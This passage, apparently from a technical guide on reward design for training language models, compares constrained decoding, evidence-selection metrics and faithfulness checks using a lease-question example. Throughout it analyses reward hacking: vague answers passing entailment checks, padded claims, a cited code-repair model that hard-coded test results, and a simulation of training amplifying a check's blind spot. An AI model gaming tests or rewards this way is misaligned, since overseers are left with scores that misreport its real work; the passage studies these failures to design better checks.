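A developer can also skip the schema reward and prevent schema violations during generation. In constrained decoding, a program converts the schema into a grammar and tracks the output's position in it. Before the model chooses each token, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest. Output A could then end without its closing brace only if it hit the length limit. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that constrained decoding does not guarantee that the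 model will finish.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with and without constrained decoding. The models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of 14 tasks without constraints and on all 14 with them. Constraints also fixed some content errors. Two models had written receipt prices as text, but they wrote the right numbers once the grammar allowed only numbers. Other errors remained. One task needed a web search and an email, and the smallest model called only the search, which was still valid because the schema permitted a list with one call. Another model made both calls and got full marks even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

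Researchers disagree about whether the constraint itself makes answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models under 2 billion parameters on short synthetic problems. Enforcing a schema, rather than only asking for JSON in the prompt, raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a calendar task, one model filled in the meeting details correctly 91.5% of the time when only asked for JSON and 48.0% of the time with the schema enforced. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

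Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking cannot do this if everything else stays the same. Take the correct answer as a fixed sequence of tokens, and let Z be the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens at each step. Then:

probability with the mask = probability without the mask / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z exceeds 1, so the mask cannot lower the correct answer's probability if the grammar permits that answer and the prompt and prior reasoning are unchanged. The paper's experiments on eleven models are consistent with this. The paper attributes the losses in earlier studies mainly to prompts and formats that made models reason inside JSON.

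The calendar result is probably not a counterexample, because every object the model wrote without the constraint was already valid. A mask that permitted all valid JSON would have removed almost nothing. Either the two conditions differed in some other way, or the grammar excluded some valid ways of writing the object, perhaps by fixing the spacing or the order of the fields. In the second case the proof doesn't apply, because the model can no longer produce the token sequence it would have used for the right answer. Ray's advice to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final record is compatible with both papers.

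Constrained decoding can fail on complex schemas. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that each provider's constrained mode supports only a subset of the JSON Schema standard. It also reports that GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% with the mode on. When Lu and colleagues used the constrained decoder XGrammar on SchemaBench, an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 35.4% to 7.7%, mostly because the decoder rejected the schemas as unsupported. Singh and colleagues enforced a schema on three models and found that accuracy on individual values hardly changed, while the share of valid responses rose for two models and fell for the third.

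Speed is a weaker objection to constrained decoding than it once was. Hu and Wu measured a sixfold slowdown with the decoder Outlines and present it as a main reason to train for structure instead. In Chavan's tests, Outlines reduced generation speed by 9% to 13% for most models and took a few seconds to compile each schema. XGrammar reduced generation speed by less than 4% for most models.

### Constrained decoding during training

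If the trainer samples with the mask on, every completed output passes the schema check. The schema reward is then constant and cancels out of the advantage, so the remaining rewards can be used to score content. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains this way because a mask can force a model into tokens it had given low probability, from which it continues to a valid but wrong output. Training shifts probability towards valid outputs that are also good, and it improved on ordinary constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes.

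Masking rescales the permitted tokens' probabilities to sum to 1 at each step, so an output can look likely even if the model gave almost no probability to any of its tokens before masking. Tuccio and colleagues therefore generate outputs with the mask but compute the probabilities for the rewards and the update without it.

A model can exploit the reward even when all its samples are valid. *GrammarRL* uses two rewards and no gold labels. The first reward measures how likely the output is given the input, and the second measures how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. On a text classification task, training the smallest model on either reward alone lowered its score from 0.38 to about 0.3, while training on both raised it slightly to 0.39. Among valid outputs, the first reward tends to favour uninformative ones, and the second favours tokens that lead to bad continuations.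 Changing the grammar also requires retraining.

For the lease record, it makes sense to enforce the schema at deployment by default, since any constrained decoder should be able to handle four flat fields. If the same mask is applied when sampling during training, the schema reward needs to cover only the failures the mask doesn't prevent, such as outputs cut off by the length limit and violations of any cross-field rules the decoder doesn't support.

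### When nearly every output passes

As a model learns to produce valid outputs, a schema reward provides less training signal. If 99% of outputs pass, then in about 85% of groups of 16 every output passes, and the reward has no effect on the advantages. It still keeps the average total reward high, which can make a run look more successful than it is.

Some researchers withdraw the reward at that point. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which trains models to write solver programs, gives a reward of only 0.1 for passing a minimal schema check and reduces such rewards as training proceeds. Hu and colleagues switch on six auxiliary rewards, including the schema reward, one at a time. They turn each one off when the score on a separate development set stops improving, then restore the best checkpoint from that period. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.779 on a legal benchmark this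 way, compared with 0.767 with all six rewards on throughout, 0.768 with none of them, and 0.767 without reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore came from the scheduling, though the experiment does not isolate the schema reward.

The schema check is still worth running after its reward is removed, because it takes almost no compute and a later fall in the pass rate would show that the model is losing the format while it learns something else. The check cannot detect a model that keeps the format but gives uninformative answers. For example, a record with "answerable" set to true, P1 as evidence, "lease" as the quote and "See the lease" as the answer passes every line of the pseudocode.

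## Checking what the output selected

A record can fit the schema and still cite the wrong passages, so the next check compares the selection with the gold set. The same arithmetic works for passages, database columns and tools:

- Exact match is 1 if the chosen set and the gold set are identical, and 0 otherwise.
- Precision is the share of the chosen items that belong to the gold set.
- Recall is the share of the gold items that the output chose.
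- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.
- Jaccard overlap works as it does for schema keys: shared items divided by all the items in either set.

None of these measures depends on order. The program has to normalise names first, or it will count "total" and "orders.total" as two columns. It also needs a rule for when the output's list is empty, because precision is then 0/0. A sensible rule gives 1 if the gold set is also empty and 0 otherwise.

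| Selection | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: P2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| C: P2, P5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: P1, P4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P1, P2, P5 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| All six | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Output A scores 0 throughout because the program can't read its list.

### What each measure teaches

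Recall alone gives full marks for citing all six passages. *LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026), which trains models to list the relevant chunks of a long document before answering, rejects it for that reason. Precision alone gives B full marks, so a model trained on it would learn to cite only the passage it is most sure of.

Exact match has neither loophole, but it is sparse. Six passages allow 64 selections, and only one of them scores. Some indirect evidence suggests that this matters for small models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared three final-answer rewards for training a 0.8-billion-parameter model. Training with exact match did worse than training with either version of word-level F1 on all three random seeds, even when the models were evaluated by exact match. The experiment rewarded answers,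 not selections, but sparse rewards should hurt both in the same way.

F1 rewards partial progress, even when it isn't good enough. If A to E form a group and F1 is the only reward, C gets an advantage of +1.58, B gets +0.79 and the others get −0.79 each. The update therefore encourages B's selection, even though B's answer is wrong because the selection omits a passage. Exact match would give B an advantage of −0.5, the same as D.

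A variant called F-beta lets the developer weight recall more heavily:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Chen and colleagues got the best results with β = 2. With lower values, the model missed text it needed, and with higher values, it included irrelevant text. However, the right value depends on how many items there are to choose from. With β = 2, citing all six lease passages scores 0.71, while B scores only 0.56. If there were 64 passages, citing all of them would score 0.14. A developer with a short list of candidates should calculate the score for selecting everything before using a β from another paper.

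The size of the gain from a selection reward is less clear than the individual papers suggest. On LongBench v2, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long documents, Chen and colleagues' models scored 3.8 to 6.7 points higher with the selection reward than with an answer reward alone. In *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026), adding F1 over passage identifiers to the reward raised scores on the same benchmark by only 1.0 to 1.3 points. Both papers trained Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 3.8 points in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 1.0 in *MAVEN*. Chen and colleagues used five times as many training examples and gave most of the selection reward only when the answer was also right, so the choice of β may explain little of the difference.

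The theoretical argument for a selection reward is sound. With an answer reward, the model learns to choose a needed chunk only from outputs that also include the other chunks that make it useful, and such outputs are rare. A selection reward credits each needed chunk whether or not the others were chosen. But it can't replace the answer reward. A model trained on selection alone improved quickly on the benchmark and then got worse.

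### Tying the verdict to the evidence

He and colleagues' *Veri-R1* makes the reward for a correct verdict depend on the evidence. The model may search a fixed collection of text up to three times before it labels a claim "support", "refute" or "not enough info". Its reward is:

total = label reward × validity weight + evidence reward + format reward

The label reward is 2 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The evidence reward is the Jaccard overlap with the gold set, and the format reward is 1 or 0. The validity weight is 1 if the output lists all the gold evidence, 0.5 if it lists more than half, and 0 otherwise. He et al. added this weight to stop the model from, for example, answering "support" after checking only one part of a claim. The 0.5 level is meant to make the reward less sparse.

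Treating the lease answer as the label gives these totals:

| Output | Label × validity | Evidence | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "60 days", citing only P5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "60 days", citing all six | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 3.33 |

D loses its whole label reward, as intended, and ends up below B, which has the wrong answer. In the P5 row, one of two gold passages falls short because the threshold requires more than half, so the half weight can only apply when a claim has at least three pieces of gold evidence. Citing everything keeps the full validity weight, and only the evidence reward discourages it.

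He and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models and removed one part of the reward at a time. Without the evidence reward, the Qwen model's evidence score rose for about 40 steps and then fell, but it kept improving with the reward. Without the validity weight, both models less often combined the right label with all the gold evidence. The Qwen model also began to leave out gold evidence after about 60 steps and only partly recovered. These are training curves, apparently from single runs, so the direction of each effect is more trustworthy than its size.

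The full reward's effect on surplus citations is easier to measure. On the FEVER benchmark of short claims, the Qwen model initially gave the right label with all the gold evidence 47.2% of the time, but did so without surplus citations only 19.0% of the time. After training, these figures rose to 55.9% and 49.1%. Most of the gain in the second figure came from dropping unneeded citations. On FEVEROUS, one of the two training datasets, both figures rose by about 12 points.

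The validity weight is always 1 when the correct label is "not enough info", because such claims often have no explicit evidence or only partly relevant facts. This exemption is reasonable, but it makes "not enough info" an easier way to earn the label reward. Suppose the model gives "support" a 50% probability and "not enough info" 25%, and expects to have found all the gold evidence for 40% of supported claims. Ignoring the half weight, "support" has an expected label reward of 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and "not enough info" has 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The model would have a higher expected reward if it chose "not enough info", even though that label is half as likely to be right, and it could keep the same evidence list either way.

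He and colleagues did not train a model without the exemption, and their results by label are mixed. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the Qwen model's accuracy on "not enough info" claims rose from 63.7% to 90.3%. The test set has equal numbers of each label, so the overall accuracy implies that the model labelled about 50% of the other claims correctly both before and after training, which is consistent with over-declining. This calculation assumes that "not enough info" answers needed only the right label to count, since the evidence requirement was relaxed for them. By the same calculation, the model improved by 8 to 15 points on supported and refuted claims in the three other datasets with all three labels. The exemption may have shifted some behaviour, but it didn't make the model over-decline in general.

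### Where gold selections come from

People can mark the evidence by hand, as annotators did for the fact-checking datasets, but their mistakes then become part of the reward. In an example from He and colleagues, the claim is that "Honda Racing" is an annual event, but the evidence marked as correct describes a motorcycle called the Honda Winner. A model that found a relevant passage would score zero for it.

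In database work, a program can extract the gold tables and columns from a reference query, as *TRUST-SQL* does. This takes little work and identifies exactly what that query used, but other queries may be just as good. If a table stores both an order's date and its year, a question about sales in 2025 can use either column, and the reference query will contain only one.

Synthetic data avoids hand annotation. Chen and colleagues grouped related chunks of a document and had a large model write questions, answers and lists of the chunks needed. They then had the same model grade the results, and kept one question per document if it scored above 9 out of 10. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.6 on LongBench v2 when trained on the best-rated candidates, compared with 36.6 for middling candidates and 34.8 for the worst. Still, a model that grades its own questions will probably miss some of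 the errors it made in writing them.

In *MagicSelector*, the HONOR Agentic Search Team (2026) reversed the process to build a dataset of phone-assistant conversations. They sampled the tools first, then had a model write requests that call for them. The gold tools are therefore known from the start, but other tools might also work.

### When several selections support the same answer

Suppose the lease file had a seventh passage, P7, a letter from the landlord saying, "The notice period to end your lease is now 60 days." An output that cited only P7 would have good support for its answer, but it would score 0 on every measure against the gold set {P2, P5}, the same as D. The *Veri-R1* formula would also remove the label reward, leaving a total of 1 out of 4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer correctly from alternative evidence, but their selection reward still compares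 each output with one gold set.

The simplest remedy is to list the acceptable sets, here {P2, P5} and {P7}. The program scores the output against each set and keeps the highest score. Merging the sets into one gold set would be a mistake, because C would then get an F1 of 0.8 for omitting P7, and an output citing only P7 would get 0.5.

One practical way to find the alternatives is to sample outputs before training and review those with a correct answer but a low selection score. Some will be like D, and the rest will contain selections that the annotators missed. For SQL, the developer can collect several correct queries and extract the columns from each. The filter used by He and colleagues kept only claims where GPT-4o chose exactly the gold evidence, so it probably removed many claims with alternative evidence. That makes the reward more accurate during training but doesn't address the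 same problem in later use.

### Scoring a selection by its use

The other remedy does without a gold selection and tests whether the chosen evidence is enough to produce the right answer:

1. A program takes the identifiers from the output and looks up the text of those passages.
2. It gives a model the question and that text, leaving out the other passages and the original output's reasoning.
3. The model answers.
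4. The program compares this new answer with the gold answer, and the result is the selection score.

For the lease, assuming that the second model reads sensibly, scoring its answers by word-level F1 would give:

| Selection | Answer from the selection alone | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 30 days | 0.5 |
| P5 | 60 days | 1 |
| P2, P5 | 60 days | 1 |
| P7 | 60 days | 1 |
| P1, P4 | none | 0 |
| All six | 60 days | 1 |

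P7 now gets full marks without anyone having to list it. But the wrong answer "30 days" gets half marks because it shares the word "days" with the right one, so exact match would be better for short answers like this. The score also doesn't penalize citing everything. P5, the amendment, counts as enough on its own, although a tenant who saw only P5 couldn't read the clause it changes. The score measures whether a selection is sufficient for a model, which is a lower standard than being useful to a person. It doesn't show that the output's own answer follows from the selection, so that needs a separate check.

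*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of score to train a system called EviOmni. Given a question and five retrieved passages, EviOmni writes its reasoning, then an extract of the evidence, then an answer. The trainer generates three answers to score: one from the passages and reasoning, one from the extract alone, and one from everything. For the second, it deletes the passages and reasoning from the input and has the model process what remains from scratch. Blocking the model's attention to the deleted text would not be enough, because the model's internal representation of the extract already contains information from it.

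The average word-level F1 of the three answers has a weight of 0.8, and length and format have weights of 0.1 each. The length reward favours short extracts but stops increasing once the extract is 90% shorter than the passages, so the model doesn't gain by writing almost nothing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also set a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage, so normalisation doesn't magnify tiny differences in score.

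The extracts worked well as a substitute for the passages. On Natural Questions, the dataset used for training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version got 41.1% of answers exactly right from extracts 38 times shorter than the passages, compared with 42.0% from the full passages. The evidence for this reward is weaker. Training on the extract-only answer gave an average of 39.1% over three datasets, while training on the answer from everything gave 38.6% and combining all three rewards gave 39.5%.

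EviOmni's reward also doesn't compare the extract, which is free text, with the passages. This matters for the lease record because a model could write "The notice period is 60 days" as its extract and score perfectly even if no passage contained those words. Having a program look up the passages by identifier, as in the first step above, prevents this.

Gao and Marttinen replace the second model's written answer with a probability. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model, called the verifier, reads the question and the selected evidence, and the program measures how surprising it finds the gold answer, as an average loss per token. The value of a selection is:

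value = (loss without evidence − loss with evidence) / loss without evidence

If the loss is 2.0 without evidence and 0.2 with P2 and P5, their value is 0.9. P2 alone might raise the loss to 3.0 by making "30 days" look right, for a value of −0.5. Subtracting the loss without evidence matters because the verifier may be able to answer some questions, such as one about a famous film, without any passages. *LongR (2026)* also uses a verifier to measure how much uncertainty the quoted passages remove, and it averages over unique quotes so that repeating a quote doesn't increase the reward.

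The program can also use this value to divide credit among passages. It removes one passage, recalculates the value and credits the passage with the difference. Here P2 would get almost no credit, because P5 is enough without it. If an output cited both P5 and P7, neither would get much, because each makes the other unnecessary. Gao and Marttinen reduced this problem by also crediting a passage for the improvement it brings when the model adds it. They also excluded training questions where one passage supplied more than 80% of the value, a rule that would probably exclude the lease question.

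Their method scored 3.2 to 4.0 points higher on LongBench v2 than the best alternative with a gold-set F1 reward, and it kept fewer irrelevant passages. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of use-based scoring, because their model edits its evidence list step by step and gets a separate reward for each addition, removal or link between passages. Results were much worse when they calculated those rewards from the final list only, so scoring individual edits was an important part of the gain.

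*MagicSelector* applies a related idea to tools. Its model splits a request such as "message Ana and set an alarm" into separate tasks, and a search program ranks the available tools for each. The "counterfactual" reward compares the merged ranking with the ranking for the unsplit request. It rewards any improvement in the position of the right tools, with a bonus if only the merged list contains all of them and a penalty if only the unsplit list does. This measures how much splitting helps the search, but it doesn't check that the tools complete the task, and it still needs labels for the correct tools.

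The unsplit ranking's score is the same for every output in a GRPO group, so subtracting it cancels out when the trainer subtracts the group mean. The comparison affects the advantages only because a split that worsens the ranking earns 0 instead of a negative score, so all harmful splits get the same score.

When this was the only reward, the model learned to repeat tasks. Its duplication rate rose to 5.24%, and its ranking score was 90.6 on familiar kinds of tools but 78.6 on unfamiliar ones. The HONOR team therefore combined it with a learned reward for well-formed splits. Even then, splitting added little once the team had trained the search and ranking models. It raised the ranking score from 59.4 to 59.9 on one benchmark and from 96.0 to 96.3 on another, and on a third it made the top-ranked tool slightly less likely to be right.

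## Checking that the answer is supported by its sources

A selection score compares the cited passages with a gold set and doesn't assess the answer, so an output that cited P2 and P5 and then answered "90 days" would get full marks for selection. The faithfulness check compares the answer with the cited text rather than with the gold answer, so its result can differ from that of a correctness check in both directions. Output B gives the wrong answer but is faithful, because it reports P2 accurately. Output D gives the right answer, but the passages it cites are about the parties and repairs and don't mention notice, so it is unfaithful.

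These verdicts depend on which text the check reads:

| Output | Matches the gold answer | Cited passages support it | All six passages support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: "30 days", citing P2 | no | yes | no, because P5 amends P2 |
| C: "60 days", citing P2 and P5 | yes | yes | yes |
| D: "60 days", citing P1 and P4 | yes | no | yes |

If the check reads all six passages, the verdicts on B and D flip, and the result is close to a second correctness score. To test whether the cited passages support the answer, the program has to look them up and leave out the rest.

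### Support for the answer and faithful reasoning

Many papers use "faithfulness" for a property of the model's written reasoning instead. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) separate two meanings in *GRACE*, a benchmark unrelated to Zhao and colleagues' training method of the same name. A reasoning step has context faithfulness if the supplied text supports it, and process faithfulness if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. If a model writes "Leases usually require 60 days" and relies on that belief, but the supplied text doesn't support it, the step has process faithfulness but not context faithfulness.

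*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In one experiment, a model was trained to repair code with a reward for passing visible tests. It soon passed nearly all of them, but its accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32% because it had learned to hard-code the expected results. Training for faithful reasoning did not stop the hard-coding, but explicit references to it appeared far more often in the model's reasoning. This helps people monitor the model, but it doesn't show whether a cited passage supports an answer.

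Other definitions of faithfulness fall in between. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (*Beyond Correctness*, 2025) train models that alternate between reasoning and searching, and measure whether the reasoning motivates each search, uses the retrieved text, and supports the final answer. Liu and Wang (*Think Through Uncertainty*, 2026) call a claim faithful if it matches the model's own earlier reasoning. A developer who borrows a "faithfulness reward" from a paper should first check which two texts it compares.

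The lease record has no reasoning field, so its check covers only the stated answer. But D's fault often occurs in reasoning too. In Pham and colleagues' test set, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. One model was asked for the main airport of the city where a footballer's team was based. The passages didn't say that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, but the model used its own knowledge of this and named the right airport. The test set consists of traces on which three automatic judges disagreed, so the percentage may differ for ordinary outputs.

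### Matching quotations

The most mechanical check is whether each quote appears in the passage it cites. The program looks up the passage, normalizes capitalization, spacing and quotation marks in both texts, and searches for the quote. The score is the share of quotes it finds. This needs no model and almost no compute.

Exact matching will reject a good quote over a hyphen left by a line break. Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences, but a small difference can change the meaning. P2's sentence has 66 characters, so a model that changed "30 days" to "60 days" in its quote would still match 98.5% of the characters. A fuzzy matcher should therefore require numbers, dates and negations to be identical.

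The easiest way to pass the check without supporting the claim is to copy a true sentence that doesn't bear on it, as D does. A second test catches D by checking whether the answer appears in the quotes. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of test between a model's last block of reasoning and its answer. They acknowledge that it can reject legitimate paraphrases and inferences. For example, "sixty days" might fail against "60 days". The test can also accept an unsupported answer. P5 contains the words "30 days" because it replaces them, so the answer "30 days" would pass with P5 as its only source.

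### Entailment models

An entailment model is a classifier that reads two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second. For the lease record, the check works like this:

1. The program looks up the cited passages and joins them into one text.
2. It turns the question and the answer into a full sentence, such as "The notice period that ends the lease is 60 days."
3. The entailment model estimates the probability that the passages imply the sentence.
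4. The program accepts the answer if the probability exceeds a threshold.

The first step matters because, if the program tested each passage separately and required only one to pass, an answer of "30 days" that cites both P2 and P5 would be accepted based on P2 alone.

Checking each claim takes one run of a fairly small model. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) use a 7-billion-parameter verifier in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, and *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses an entailment model to score citations.

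Entailment models have trouble with short answers. When Zhou and colleagues tested whether one search model's answers followed from its reasoning, the word-matching test accepted 80.8% of them on the Natural Questions dataset, and the entailment model accepted 58.3%. After reading examples, they concluded that the entailment model was often rejecting answers that did follow from the reasoning, so they used word matching instead. They had given the entailment model the bare answer, so writing it out as a sentence, as in step 2, might remove some of these errors. Magomere and colleagues found the opposite error, in which claims with several parts could pass when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

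The easiest way to exploit this check is to answer vaguely, because a source is more likely to imply a weaker claim. P2 implies that a tenant can end the lease by written notice, so the answer "written notice" passes even though it leaves out the length of the notice period. Checks that look only for contradictions are even easier to pass. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes an earlier reward of this kind, in which a verifier tests whether a response contradicts the retrieved documents. If those documents were the passages D cites, D would pass, since a clause about repairs can't contradict a claim about the notice period.

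### Judges with a checklist

A language-model judge can apply several tests at once. For the lease record, the developer might give it the question, the cited passages and the answer, and ask it to quote evidence for each of these:

- Does the answer settle the question that the user asked?
- Do the cited passages state or imply it?
- Does any cited passage amend or contradict it?
- Does it keep qualifications such as dates, conditions and "almost all"?

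Here is how the checks would treat some answers to the lease question, assuming that the models read correctly:

| Output | Quotes are real | Answer appears in quotes | Entailment | Checklist judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: "30 days", citing P2 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| C: "60 days", citing P2 and P5 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| D: "60 days", citing P1 and P4 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
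| "30 days", citing P5 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| "Written notice", citing P2 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

B passes every check, as it should, because the answer and selection rewards penalize its wrong answer and missing passage. A doesn't parse, so the program can't read its quotes. E makes no claim, so a carelessly written rule would pass it by default.

Some evidence suggests that the checklist itself helps. Pham and colleagues asked models to label each reasoning step as faithful or unfaithful, with and without a list of error types such as contradiction, confusion between entities and overreaching. (One overreaching step turned a passage about almost all advances in genetics into a claim about every advance.) The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had an F1 of 77.5 with the list and 68.8 without it. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 81.5, though again on cases selected for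 being hard. Fine-tuning raised the scores of 8-billion-parameter models from 50 or less to between 66 and 71.

Judges are also expensive, since every training step may require hundreds of calls. Zhou and colleagues considered a large judge impractical for training, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of them. On 100 examples that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, the smaller model's labels matched the researcher's 91 times and Claude's matched 85 times. The difference is too small to show that the smaller model is better than Claude, but the result suggests that it is not much worse.

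*LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter judge directly, and the judge agreed with human labels on faithfulness in 91 of 100 cases. This agreement rate doesn't show whether the nine errors were false accepts or false rejects. If 80 of the 100 cases were faithful and all nine errors were false accepts, the judge would have accepted nine of the 20 unfaithful cases, or 45%.

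If the score is an average over claims, a model can game it by making very few. One safe claim averages 1, while five claims of which four are good average 0.8. Adding up the good claims instead would encourage padding. Liu and Wang's reward, which scores claims for correctness against outside evidence, avoids both by charging for each claim:

reward = number of correct claims − 0.6 × number of claims

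A single correct claim now earns 0.4, four correct claims out of five earn 1, and five out of ten earn −1. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being correct. True but irrelevant claims would still raise the reward, as would vague ones, so Liu and Wang give the whole output −1 if it fails a threshold for relevance, verifiability or matching the model's reasoning. The other factuality reward that *Only Say What You Know* describes adds terms for detail and relevance to prevent overly short responses.

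### How a small error rate becomes a large one

Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are faithful, and the check accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It is right 90% of the time. Of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 270 of the 300 faithful ones and 70 of the 700 unfaithful ones. The share of accepted outputs that are unfaithful is therefore:

70 / (270 + 70) ≈ 21%

The share of accepted outputs that are unfaithful is twice the false-accept rate because unfaithful outputs are so common before the check. GRPO gives the 70 accepted outputs that are unfaithful the same faithfulness reward as the 270 that are faithful, so it reinforces both.

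Whether training makes this better or worse depends on why the check accepts those 70. If the errors are random, training shrinks the unfaithful share of accepted outputs, because no kind of unfaithful output is especially well rewarded and faithful outputs come to dominate. But errors in a fixed program or model are seldom random. The same entailment model will accept the same vague phrasing every time, and a policy can learn to use that phrasing on every prompt.

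As a simplification, suppose that all 70 false accepts come from one habit, such as vagueness, that the check always accepts, and that the check always rejects other unfaithful outputs. Suppose also that in each round of training, the policy produces each kind of output in proportion to how many the check accepted in the previous round.

| Rounds of training | Outputs that are faithful | Outputs the check accepts | Accepted outputs that are unfaithful |
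|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 34% | 21% |
| 1 | 79% | 92% | 22% |
| 10 | 60% | 94% | 43% |
| 20 | 34% | 97% | 68% |

The measured score rises throughout. Actual faithfulness rises sharply at first, while training removes the unfaithful outputs that the check can catch, and then loses nearly all of the gain. It falls because the check accepts the habit 100% of the time and faithful outputs only 90% of the time. False rejections therefore matter as much as false accepts here, so there is good reason to worry about entailment models that reject short answers. Real training is slower, and a reward for the right answer would oppose the habit, but the check would still push the model towards it. A faithful answer is also harder to learn, since the model has to find the right evidence for each question, while a vague answer works for any question.

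The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that fabricated reasoning can persist even when a reward scores each step. As a defence, the reward in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) scores each sentence of reasoning for support and also measures its similarity to the text before it, presumably because a sentence that repeats earlier text is easy to support. A developer gains more from requiring two checks when their errors overlap less. Quotation matching and entailment work well together because quotation matching rejects invented quotes and entailment rejects irrelevant ones, though neither catches vagueness. A developer can estimate both checks' error rates on prepared answers before training, but the estimates may stop applying as training makes the model's outputs less like those answers.

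### What happened to answer accuracy

Two of the papers trained the same model with and without a faithfulness reward and measured its answers. Accuracy rose slightly in nearly every comparison:

| Experiment | Measure | Without faithfulness reward | With faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, reward introduced late | exact match, seven datasets | 43.1 | 44.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, reward from the start | exact match, seven datasets | 43.1 | 43.3 |
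| Pham and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | F1, multi-step questions | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| | F1, logic questions | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| Pham and colleagues, 4 billion | F1, multi-step questions | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| | F1, logic questions | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| Pham and colleagues, 8 billion | F1, multi-step questions | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| | F1, logic questions | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Zhou and colleagues gave the right answer a weight of 1 and put only 0.05 on whether the reasoning used the retrieved text. Some runs also put 0.02 on whether the answer appeared in the reasoning. Weights above 0.05 made performance worse. They left the faithfulness rewards out for the first pass through the data and phased them in over the next half pass. Three repeat runs scored between 44.2 and 44.6, so the gain of about 1.5 points probably isn't a fluke of one run, although the researchers didn't repeat the baseline.

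The run without the delay is harder to interpret. Its measured faithfulness was 76.6%, compared with 69.7% for the delayed run and 60.8% for the baseline, but it was less accurate than the delayed run. In preliminary experiments with the rewards applied directly, accuracy fell slightly below the baseline. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the results would look the same if the model really did stick more closely to its sources and answered less well as a result. The faithfulness scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because they came from the same model that supplied the reward. Scores from an independent judge or a sample of human labels could be.

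Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that a format reward, though apparently harmless, may weaken a model's use of its sources. They tested a version of the search model that other researchers had trained with an added format reward. Its accuracy, 43.6%, was about the same as the baseline's, but its measured use of retrieved text was only 36.3%, and its reasoning contained the final answer only 15.0% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the baseline. It often went straight from the retrieved documents to another search without discussing them. Neither the answer score nor the format score would have revealed these problems.

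Pham and colleagues' reward adds the answer's word-level F1 to the fraction of reasoning steps that a 4-billion-parameter judge model labels faithful, and subtracts 1 if the format is wrong. Training with the answer reward alone lowered faithfulness below the untrained model's level at two of the three model sizes. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, faithfulness fell from 67.7 to 63.6, even though accuracy rose. Adding the faithfulness reward brought faithfulness to 74.6.

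Two larger models did the final scoring, which is better than reusing the training judge. But that judge learned from labels supplied by models closely related to both, so all of them may miss the same errors. The score is also easy to inflate because it is the fraction of steps that are good. A trace with one bad step in three scores 0.67, and adding three steps that merely restate a passage raises that to 0.83. Padding alone wouldn't explain why the answers also improved, though.

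Magomere and colleagues trained a model to split a sentence into smaller claims for a verifier to check, and measured the accuracy of the fact-checking. The full training raised the average F1 over six settings from 69.2 to 71.8. The reward gives equal weight to format, whether the verifier reaches the right verdict, and a judge's checklist. On the checklist, a claim scores zero unless it is a single complete sentence with one verifiable proposition. A claim that passes gets 0.40 for being specific enough to search for, 0.30 for naming things explicitly, 0.15 for keeping qualifications and 0.15 for adding nothing ungrounded. An invented detail therefore lowers the score by only 0.15, so the checklist enforces verifiability much more strongly than faithfulness.

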